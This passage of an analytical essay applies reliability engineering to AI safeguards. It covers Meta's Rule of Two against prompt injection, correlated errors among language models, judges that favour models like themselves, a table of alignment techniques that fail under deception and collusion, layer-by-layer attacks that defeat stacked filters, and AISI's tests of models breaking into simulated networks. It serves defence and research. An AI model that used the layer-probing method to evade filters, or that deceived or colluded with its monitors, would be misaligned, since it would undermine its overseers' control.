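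US fire rules for reactors come closer to the survival test because they specify both the event and the time available. Any single fire must leave undamaged one full set of the equipment needed for hot shutdown, in which the reactor has stopped but is still hot. Cold shutdown is less urgent, so a fire may damage both sets of equipment for it if the plant can repair one within 72 hours using what it has on site.

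The oil industry's simpler *two-barrier rule* requires at least two separate barriers between the fluid and the opening before a crew opens a pipe that carries fluid at high pressure or temperature. If the pipe runs from a wellhead to the processing plant, the crew can close the production wing valve and the upper master valve, so that one holds if the other leaks. But two valves of the same make may have the same defect. Offshore pressure vessels often use two different devices, a pressure switch that shuts off the inflow and a relief valve that releases excess pressure. A wiring fault that disables the switch needn't affect a relief valve that opens mechanically.

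### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It is a response to prompt injection, which the company, best known for Facebook, calls an unsolved weakness in all large language models. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse such instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
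- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state (for example, edit a file or make a booking) or communicate externally.

In Meta's example, an e-mail assistant reads a spam message containing an instruction to collect the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker. The theft requires all three properties, so in a fault tree they would go under an AND gate. The developer can block the theft by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from real data, or letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not work without human approval or some other reliable check.

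The customer-records agent has all three. Removing external communication entirely would close all three routes at once, which is an advantage over adding safeguards route by route. The developer would still have to notice that the upload feature counts as communication.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. It might first browse the web without access to private data, then gain access to internal systems once the developer has disabled its outside communication. The switch has to be one-way because a planted instruction from the web may still be in the agent's context (the text it is working from), and turning communication back on would give the agent all three properties.

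The obvious objection is that an agent with two of the properties can still do harm. The diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which reproduces part of the announcement, labels each overlap of exactly two of the three circles "Safe". But a coding agent that reads only trusted material and can alter live systems might delete a database by mistake. An agent that browses the web without private data could follow a planted instruction to fill in forms with spam. An agent that can't act on anything outside itself can still give a false answer to a user who then acts on it.

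Meta claims less in its text than the label "Safe" suggests. It intends the rule to prevent only the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says the rule isn't sufficient against spam, agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. In the tree, the rule blocks one important branch of the OR gate and leaves others open. So the objection to the word "Safe" is correct, but it doesn't refute the rule.

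In practice, developers often restrict a property without removing it. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant reads the web and holds private information, so it counts as [AB], but it can still make reservations and pay deposits if a person confirms them. Its safety against a malicious booking then depends heavily on that person. The company Evoke Security (2025) objects that this shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and recommends the rule as a supplement to other security measures. An agent that cannot pay is safer than one that has to ask first, though it is less useful for booking travel.

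### Preventing, limiting and revealing

The result of the survival test depends on which harm is considered, because safeguards do different things. Suppose the upload feature in the customer-records example can send 500 records a minute and the company holds 60,000, so copying them all would take two hours. If the monitoring stops the agent after ten minutes, it protects 55,000 customers but not the 5,000 whose records have already been sent. The upload route's minimal cut set for the harm "some records leak" is therefore refusal training and the filter, while the set for "all the records leak" also includes the monitoring.

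If the log survives, the company can find out whose records were stolen, warn those people and close the gap, but it can't get the records back. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss *compromise recording*, where detecting a loss can stand in for preventing it. A commander who knows that the enemy has his plan can often make a new one, which makes the stolen plan worthless. Similarly, a company can replace a stolen password if it learns of the theft before anyone uses it, but it can't replace a customer's medical history.

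Compromise recording also requires a record that the attacker can't remove. Saltzer and Schroeder compare compromise recording to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in only by damaging the cabinet, which the next person to use it will notice. Computers seldom show damage of this kind, and a clever attacker can undo the records of tampering. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of systems in which several AI agents interact, covers attackers who control shared infrastructure, including the defences themselves. Such an attacker may be able to erase the log too.

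Yang and colleagues add that a defence can act only on what it can observe and control, and that it can prevent an effect only by intervening before the effect becomes irreversible. A monitor must therefore detect a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent in less time than the harm takes. The customer-records monitor takes ten minutes to do this, so it cannot prevent a leak that takes seconds.

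Instead of making the monitor faster, the company could slow the leak by having the upload feature hold every file for fifteen minutes before sending it. The ten-minute monitor would then be in time to stop the first record from leaving. The upload route would have two minimal cut sets: one containing refusal training, the filter and the monitoring, and the other containing refusal training, the filter and the delay. The planted instruction alone would no longer be enough to cause a leak, provided it couldn't also make the agent cancel the delay.

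## How much a second safeguard adds

Holding uploads for fifteen minutes lengthens the upload route's minimal cut sets from two safeguards to three. This makes a leak less likely, but how much less depends on how often the safeguards in each set fail together.

The simplest way to estimate how often all the safeguards fail is to multiply their failure rates, as in layers of protection analysis. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* applies this to ten safety techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, all ten fail 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. In that case, a single technique that failed 1% of the time would be safer than all ten.

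Multiplying the ordinary failure rates is a shortcut. For a filter and a monitor, the rule that always holds is:

P(both fail) = P(filter fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the filter has failed)

The shortcut replaces the last term with the monitor's overall failure rate, but that rate is a poor guide to how much the monitor adds. A monitor that misses 10% of all attacks might miss 90% of those that get past the filter, or hardly any of them. Developers should therefore measure what the monitor adds by testing it on attacks that the filter has missed.

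That conditional failure rate can be much higher than the overall rate, either because one event disables both safeguards or because the same cases are hard for both. Each cause has a simple mathematical model.

### One cause that disables both

The five questions about a pair of safeguards help find common-cause failures, such as those the tsunami caused at the Fukushima plant in 2011, but they don't show how much such failures matter.

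The *beta-factor model* gives a rough answer. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each safeguard's failures, called beta, comes from causes that disable all the safeguards at once. The rest come from separate faults. Suppose two safeguards each fail on 1% of occasions and beta is one tenth. A shared cause then disables both on 0.1% of occasions, and each has a fault of its own on 0.9%:

both fail ≈ 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) = 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.108%

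If the two safeguards failed independently, both would fail together 0.01% of the time. The second safeguard is still well worth having because it cuts the failure rate about ninefold, but a designer who multiplied the two rates would have expected a hundredfold cut.

A third safeguard adds almost nothing. All three fail together on 0.1% + (0.9%)³ of occasions, which is 0.100% to three decimal places. Keeping two safeguards and halving the shared fraction would lower the rate much more, to about 0.059%. So once a system has two decent safeguards, moving one to a separate power supply can be a better use of money than buying a third.

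The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every safeguard. A bad batch of valves might disable only two out of three, and the model would then understate the value of the third. Beta is also hard to estimate. Joint failures of well-designed equipment are rare, so engineers have few to count and often rely on figures from similar equipment. Developers of AI safeguards have a much shorter record to draw on.

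### Cases that are hard for both

Two safeguards can fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, even if they have different makers, run on different machines and share no parts. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why in 1985, using a model of computer programs written by separate teams. Their reasoning applies equally well to filters.

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. Nine-tenths of the requests are easy, and each filter misses 2% of those. The other tenth are hard, perhaps because the users wrote them in a rare dialect, and each filter misses 82% of those. (The average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%.) For any particular request, a miss by one filter has no effect on the other. Yet over all requests:

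both miss = 0.9 × (2%)² + 0.1 × (82%)² = 0.036% + 6.724% = 6.76%

Together, the two filters miss nearly seven times the 1% of requests they would miss if their failures were independent. This is because 82% of the requests that get past one filter are hard ones, which the other filter is also worst at catching. The other filter therefore misses about 68% of all the requests that get past the first.

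The size of the excess has a neat form. Write *d* for the difficulty of a request, meaning the chance that a filter misses it. Both filters miss it with probability *d*², and the average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance:

average of *d*² = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*

6.76% = 1% + 5.76%

The excess equals the variance of difficulty, (0.9 × 0.08²) + (0.1 × 0.72²) = 0.0576. A variance can't be negative, so when the same requests are hard for both filters, the pair never does better than two independent filters would, and it does as well only if all requests are equally hard.

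Adding more filters of this kind does help, unlike in the beta-factor model, because each one is another chance to catch the hard requests. But the miss rate falls slowly. Three filters together would miss 5.5% of harmful requests, and ten would still miss about 1.4%, which is more than two independent filters would miss. If some requests were impossible for any of the filters to catch, adding more filters wouldn't stop those.

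Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller took the next step in 1989 by allowing different cases to be hard for different designs. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this line of work to AI models that write code and AI models that check it. If *b* is the chance that the builder makes a certain kind of mistake on a task and *t* is the chance that the checker misses it, then:

chance that a flaw escapes = (average of *b*) × (average of *t*) + covariance of *b* and *t*

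The covariance is positive when the same tasks are hard for both safeguards. It is negative when each safeguard is good at the tasks the other is bad at, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the safeguards were independent.

For example, suppose a text filter is bad at requests in code, while a monitor that watches for unusual activity on an account is bad at users who work slowly. A tenth of attacks are in code, another tenth are slow, and none are both. Each safeguard misses 82% of the attacks it is bad at and 2% of the rest, so each still misses 10% overall. But now:

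both miss = 0.8 × (2%)² + 0.2 × (82% × 2%) = 0.032% + 0.328% = 0.36%

This is about a third of the figure for independent safeguards and about a nineteenth of the figure for the two similar filters, even though every safeguard in both examples misses the same share of attacks. The result holds only if slow attacks in code never occur. If they did, both safeguards would be bad at catching them, and the advantage would shrink.

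Ghanem suggests measuring dependence with a *coincident-failure ratio*, which is the actual rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the safeguards were independent. A ratio of 1 means the safeguards fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together.

| Pair of safeguards | Each fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, in the example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
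| One tenth of failures shared | 1% | 0.01% | 0.108% | 10.8 |
| Same requests hard for both | 10% | 1% | 6.76% | 6.8 |
| Different attacks hard for each | 10% | 1% | 0.36% | 0.36 |

A company can measure the ratio for an AI code reviewer by comparing how often the reviewer misses bugs that the AI builder wrote with how often it misses bugs that someone else planted. If it misses 50% of the builder's bugs and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2.5. Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever a model changes, since separate companies can license the same model.

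Conventional software tools could plausibly give lower ratios. A program that checks for memory errors doesn't rely on what a language model has learned about normal code, so there is no particular reason to expect it to miss the same bugs. But it only finds the types of fault its programmers had in mind, and it can't detect when the specification itself is wrong.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

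It is mathematically possible for joint failures to be much more common than independence predicts, but only experiments can establish whether this happens in practice. The classic experiment tested *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, a computer runs them all, and the majority answer is used. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as the number of versions grows.

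In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Two or more programs failed on the same input far too often for their failures to be plausibly independent. In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant, they found that a few types of mistake, mostly in the geometry, accounted for most of these shared failures.

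Supporters of N-version programming, including its co-inventor Algirdas Avizienis, objected that the experiment had not followed the careful development process the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested the assumption of independence and had not claimed that the method was useless. Les Hatton later argued that several versions could still be worth their cost without independence, which is compatible with Knight and Leveson's position. In the beta-factor example, assuming independence gives an estimate that is off by a factor of ten, but the second safeguard still prevents about nine failures in ten.

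In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million further inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

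Many of the agents made the same mistake. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The circle through all three is much too large if the points lie almost in a line. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Among 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

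Ron and colleagues then tested every possible group of three programs, taking a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they take as strong evidence for the method. That drop somewhat overstates the benefit, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, the average would have been about 173. Voting removes such an outlier well because two better programs outvote it. It did much less to remove mistakes that programs shared, and the 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419.

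Voting also prevented some ordinary failures. About 68% of the groups (11,844) never failed. In 10,296 of those, at least two of the programs had no failures, so the vote could not be wrong. The other 1,548 groups contained two or three faulty programs but never failed, because no two programs in the same group failed on the same input.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

One missile program is a narrow test. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 competition problems, twelve models and five programming languages. The study kept only programs that passed three basic tests, left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, and compared which of the other tests each program failed.

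On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. The share rose to 72% on extreme inputs, such as the largest number that a problem allows, where a backup would be most useful.

A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain it would have brought if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Writing the programs in different languages helped a little, and asking the models for unconventional solutions hardly helped. The best pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 69% with five programs, so it is worth choosing models for how differently they fail.

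Failures that looked different could still have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failed tests, but most of the programs ignored the layout of a grid and relied on totals such as its size. Someone who compared only the test results would have thought the programs quite diverse.

These results come from votes, and most safeguards don't work by voting. A vote goes wrong when most of its members do, whereas a series of filters that can each block a request lets it through only if they all miss it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

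The case for letting each of fifteen filters block requests is weaker than it looks, because some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses and because false alarms add up. If each filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others, together they block 26%. That would anger many customers, and the company would probably start turning filters off.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a large pool fails at once, the closest equivalent to a failure of every safeguard. All 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). Chen also calculated an expected rate from the correlation between each pair of models' errors, and it was about 2%, less than half the observed rate.

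Checking safeguards in pairs may not show how often they all fail together. Suppose three filters each miss 100 requests in 1,000, and each pair has 10 misses in common. Every pair looks independent, since 10% of 10% is 1%. If each pair shares a different 10 requests, the three filters never all fail on the same request. But if all the pairs share the same 10, all three fail on 1% of requests, which is ten times the 0.1% expected if the three were independent. The figures for the pairs are identical in both cases, so only a test of all three filters together can distinguish them.

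The size of Chen's gap is uncertain. With only 17 problems to count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A cruder measure of correlation would also have predicted 0.16% instead of 2%, which would have made the gap look far larger. When the models had to write out answers to graduate-level science questions instead of choosing from a list, the whole pool failed on 12.7% of them. Attackers don't give a filter a list of options either, so multiple-choice tests may make a set of AI safeguards look better than it is.

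Small language models' estimates of numerical quantities fit Eckhardt and Lee's explanation well. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that one model's repeated answers to a question varied almost independently around its average for that question. But the average was often wrong, so across questions the errors of repeated answers correlated at 0.73 to 0.91. The errors of different models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60. Asking a different model is therefore better than asking the same one again, but different models still tend to err in the same direction on the same question.

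Models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes. In Chen's mix of general tests, the errors of models from the same provider family had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.46 for models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case in which one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

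There is some evidence that the problem gets worse as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of similarity between models that adjusts for their accuracy. The adjustment is needed because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Even with this adjustment, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the same trend.

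Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code. Their stronger models had less in common with the other models, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. A multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong answer, and a good model that rules out the obviously wrong options may be left with that one. A program can go wrong in many more ways. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models of the time. The trend seems fairly well supported for multiple-choice questions, but I would not assume it holds for every task a safeguard has to do.

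Similarity between models matters most when one AI checks another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, whether the answers of 39 models were correct. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. A monitor with this bias would be most lenient towards the models whose mistakes it is least able to recognise.

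### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Nobody has comparable measurements for the techniques that developers use, or hope to use, to give an AI safe aims. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai instead reason about which conditions would make each of seven techniques fail.

Three of the techniques fit easily into how developers already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. RLAIF replaces some or all of those people with an AI that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform that supervisor.

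The other four are less conventional. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

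Dung and Mai consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance;
- capability: AI becomes too capable for the technique, or improves too suddenly;
- deception: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- collusion: AIs that should check one another cooperate instead;
- emergent misalignment: narrow extra training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas;
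- checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- generalisation: a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "fails" means that they see a real chance of failure under that condition, and a dash means that they don't.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking | Generalisation |
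|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | fails | fails | – | fails | fails | fails |
| RLAIF | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | – | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | – | – | fails | – | – | – | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | – | unclear | – | – | – |
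| Iterated amplification | fails | – | – | – | – | – | fails |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation fail under almost the same conditions, except that RLHF avoids collusion because people give the feedback. A developer who used all three would therefore have close to one independent safeguard. They are also the cheapest to adopt, so a company under commercial pressure is most likely to combine these three.

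Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate may expose a deceptive model, because its opponent has a reason to point out the deception, while representation engineering doesn't rely on a human's ability to judge the answer. In the table, the only weakness they share is generalisation. Debate assumes that a model trained to argue honestly will stay honest elsewhere. Training a model on its internal representations might teach it to deceive more effectively rather than to be honest.

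The published version is inconsistent about this and some other entries. Its discussion says that representation engineering is vulnerable only to deception, but the table and the detailed analysis also include generalisation, which the analysis calls a key failure mode. The text says that deception and collusion may be problems for iterated amplification, but the table marks it as vulnerable to neither. The text also lists capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark. The case for combining debate with representation engineering still holds after these corrections, but iterated amplification looks less safe than its row suggests.

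A more serious problem is that the columns may not be independent. A deceptive model would defeat representation engineering, and it might also have a motive to collude with its opponent in a debate. Deception could then defeat both techniques, even though the table lists the failures under separate headings. Scientist AI and representation engineering share no definite weakness in the table, but if developers decline to pay for Scientist AI, only representation engineering is left.

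Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and the entries are their judgements rather than measurements. Two techniques marked "fails" in the same column might still fail on different models, and a dash doesn't mean that failure is impossible. Dung and Mai also know of no highly capable general system that uses debate. To measure how much representation engineering would add to debate, researchers would have to build such a system and count how many of the dangerous models that debate misses are caught by representation engineering.

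## What changes when the threat is a deliberate attacker

A measured rate of joint failure holds only for the mix of cases in the test. The two similar filters from the earlier example together missed 6.76% of harmful requests, mostly because both were bad at the same hard tenth of requests, such as those in a rare dialect. An attacker who finds out about the dialect will write every request in it. Each filter misses 82% of the hard requests, so together they now miss 82% × 82%, or about 67%, which is ten times the measured rate even though neither filter has changed.

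Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, carried the mathematics of joint failure over from accidents to attacks. One of their examples is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in. If P(x) is the chance that the next attack is x, and *a*(x) and *b*(x) are the chances that each detector misses it, then:

both miss = sum over all possible attacks of P(x) × *a*(x) × *b*(x)

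Designers can change *a* and *b*, but attackers choose P. A company that tests its detectors on last year's attacks learns how well they would perform if attackers kept using the same methods, but attackers have strong reasons to change them.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring each detector on each type of attack. On any one type, the pair can't miss more than the better detector misses alone, which gives a limit that doesn't depend on P. In the earlier example of a text filter that was bad at requests in code and a monitor that was bad at slow users, the two together missed 0.36% of attacks. The better safeguard for each type misses only 2%, so the pair misses at most 2% whichever type the attacker chooses. But the limit covers only tested types. An attack that is both written in code and carried out slowly is a new type, and the pair might miss 67% of those attacks.

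Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies to deliberate attacks, although some security specialists object that an attacker acts on purpose. They point out that plenty of uncertainty remains, because the attacker doesn't know the system and its owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come. Littlewood and Strigini do accept one important difference from accidents. Once intruders discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone closes it, so a long quiet period before the discovery is weak evidence about the weeks after it.

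### Independent by accident, dependent under attack

Littlewood and Strigini also discuss the internet's root name servers, which stand at the top of DNS. There were thirteen, and the service could continue if at least one worked. How much protection the other twelve added depended on the threat.

| Threat | What thirteen servers add over one |
|---|---|
| Fire, flood or hardware fault at one site | Nearly complete protection, since such faults are close to independent |
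| Physical attack on the premises | Close to thirteen times the work for the attacker |
| Guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each server | Thirteen times the work |
| A flood of traffic from hijacked computers | Possibly little, since an attack that disables one server may disable them all |
| A defect that opens a back door in every server | Almost nothing |
| Corrupting one server in a way that subverts the rest | Nothing, and the attacker can choose the easiest of the thirteen |

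Putting the servers on different continents is an excellent precaution against fire. It may work even better against a gang with explosives, because a gang with limited resources can't easily attack two places at once. But it does nothing against an attack that exploits a software defect. A good record against accidents is therefore no evidence of how well distance will protect the servers from a different kind of attack.

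Using different software on each server would help against the shared defect only if the programs happen to have different defects. Littlewood and Strigini describe a more deliberate approach, *tailored diversity*, in which designers make each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. To do this, the designers have to know which threats those are, and they can't learn that from accident statistics.

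### How feedback turns a product into a sum

An *adaptive attacker* learns from each failed attempt and changes the next one. Suppose three safeguards stand on a route, and any one attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of beating each of them. If the attacker learns only that an attempt failed, he has to get past all three at once by luck, which takes about a million tries. If he learns which safeguard blocked him, he can work on the first until something gets past it, keep whatever worked, and start on the second:

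without feedback: 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 tries

with feedback: 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 tries

A fourth safeguard of the same kind would raise the first figure to 100 million and the second to 400.

To use this shortcut, the attacker must be able to tell which safeguard stopped him. Developers often make this easy, for example by giving a filter a fixed error message that looks nothing like the model's own refusals. The trick that beat the first safeguard must also keep working while he changes the rest of the attempt. It may not, because a request garbled enough to get past a filter may be too garbled for the model to follow.

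*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) tested layered AI filters. On one dataset of harmful requests, standard attacks succeeded 0% of the time, while an attack that targeted the layers in turn succeeded 71% of the time.

Home wireless routers provide a simpler case. Wi-Fi Protected Setup was a standard that let people connect a device to their network by entering an eight-digit PIN from the router. The last digit is a checksum, which anyone can calculate from the other seven, so there are ten million possible PINs. In 2011 the security researcher Stefan Viehböck showed that an attacker didn't need to try nearly that many. As the CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) explains, the router's reply to a wrong PIN allowed an attacker to work out whether the first half was correct. He could therefore find the first four digits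 in at most 10,000 tries and the other three in at most 1,000:

10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 tries, instead of 10,000 × 1,000 = 10,000,000

This reduced the attack to a couple of hours, according to The Register's *Wi-Fi Protected Setup easily unlocked by security flaw* (2011), even though the PIN was as long as before. If the router had waited for all eight digits and then given the same reply to every wrong PIN, the attacker would again have had to try up to ten million PINs.

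Many routers also set no limit on wrong guesses. Routers made by Technicolor locked for five minutes after every five tries, and the company's own test put a complete search at 7.9 days. With the same lockout but no feedback about each half of the PIN, the waiting alone would have taken about 19 years. Technicolor then said that it would lock the router after ten wrong PINs until the owner reset it, which would give an attacker one chance in a thousand of finding even the first half.

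### Tries that somebody notices

The lockout works because it makes failed attempts expensive, and this is the defender's best reply to the sum. Suppose that each try has a 1% chance that someone notices it and acts on it. The chance of making 300 tries unnoticed is then:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

With a fourth safeguard the attacker needs 400 tries, and his chance drops to about 1.8%. So the fourth safeguard, which seemed to add a mere 100 tries, cuts his chance of success by almost two thirds. Detection makes the safeguards multiply again. (Some attackers will be lucky and finish early. Allowing for that, the chances are about 12% with three safeguards and 6% with four, so each extra safeguard roughly halves them.)

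The result depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance of detection per try. If the chance is 0.1%, an attacker gets through 300 tries unnoticed 74% of the time. Responding to a detected attempt is also hard. If the company only closes the account, the attacker can open another and continue with what he has learned. He may spread 300 tries over 300 accounts, none of which looks suspicious by itself. He may also practise on a router or filter he has bought, where the defender can't see him.

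OpenAI has worked on connecting such attempts. It says that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it improved how its safeguards handle information from across a user's conversations, and that the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts assessed as higher risk. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if every attempt had the same 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about twelve attempts on average. Connecting those attempts probably matters more than raising the refusal rate by another few points.

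### What counts as a realistic attack

No system can withstand an attacker with unlimited means, so the survival test covers only realistic attacks. A defender should add a limit on the number of tries to the limits on skill, access, money and time.

The limits are partly interchangeable, since money can buy skill and a stolen password can replace weeks of work. The number of tries should be considered separately because a defender can control it, as Technicolor did, even when the attacker is clever and rich. The number of tries also affects how to interpret a success rate. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

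The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has rated AI safeguards by how long an expert needs to defeat them. The time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to defeat will stop most casual users, but not an attacker who can hire the expert or find the jailbreak after the expert has posted it online.

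The class of realistic attacks can also grow while the defender's system stays the same. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this for network break-ins, using a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from the first look around to control of the whole network, across about 20 computers in four subnetworks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

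A month later, a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that this version succeeded on a second network, Cooling Tower, which the April version had failed to complete. A defender who lists dangerous models by name would have missed this change.

Both networks were weakly defended, so AISI built a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research work, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that blocks known kinds of attack. AISI had left flaws in the earlier networks for a model to find, but planted none in this one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*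 reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two models succeeded.

| Simulated network | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
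| The Last Ones (May 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (May 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The conditions behind these results favoured the attacker. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and models weren't penalised for setting off alerts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several weaknesses in the Zero Energy test too. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords wasn't running. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems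 that they should have had to break into first.

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would still have to get into the network and avoid or outpace whoever is monitoring it. The detection argument depends on that monitoring, which AISI left out of the simulation. A model that completes every simulated run may still fail on a monitored network.

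Other limitations of the test mean that a real attack could be easier than it suggests. AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could improve the model's results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

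The disabled safeguards will not be a reassuring difference for long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions, and Haigh expects open models with comparable cyber skills during 2027. Help Net Security reports that he advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. An analysis that was correct when written can now be wrong, because attacks then dismissed as unrealistic have become realistic.

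### Safeguards that work by being tedious

Many safeguards have only ever made an attack long and boring, not impossible. A company, for example, divides its network into segments, gives each its own passwords and hides the valuable files several steps in, so an intruder has to do a lot of careful work without making a mistake.

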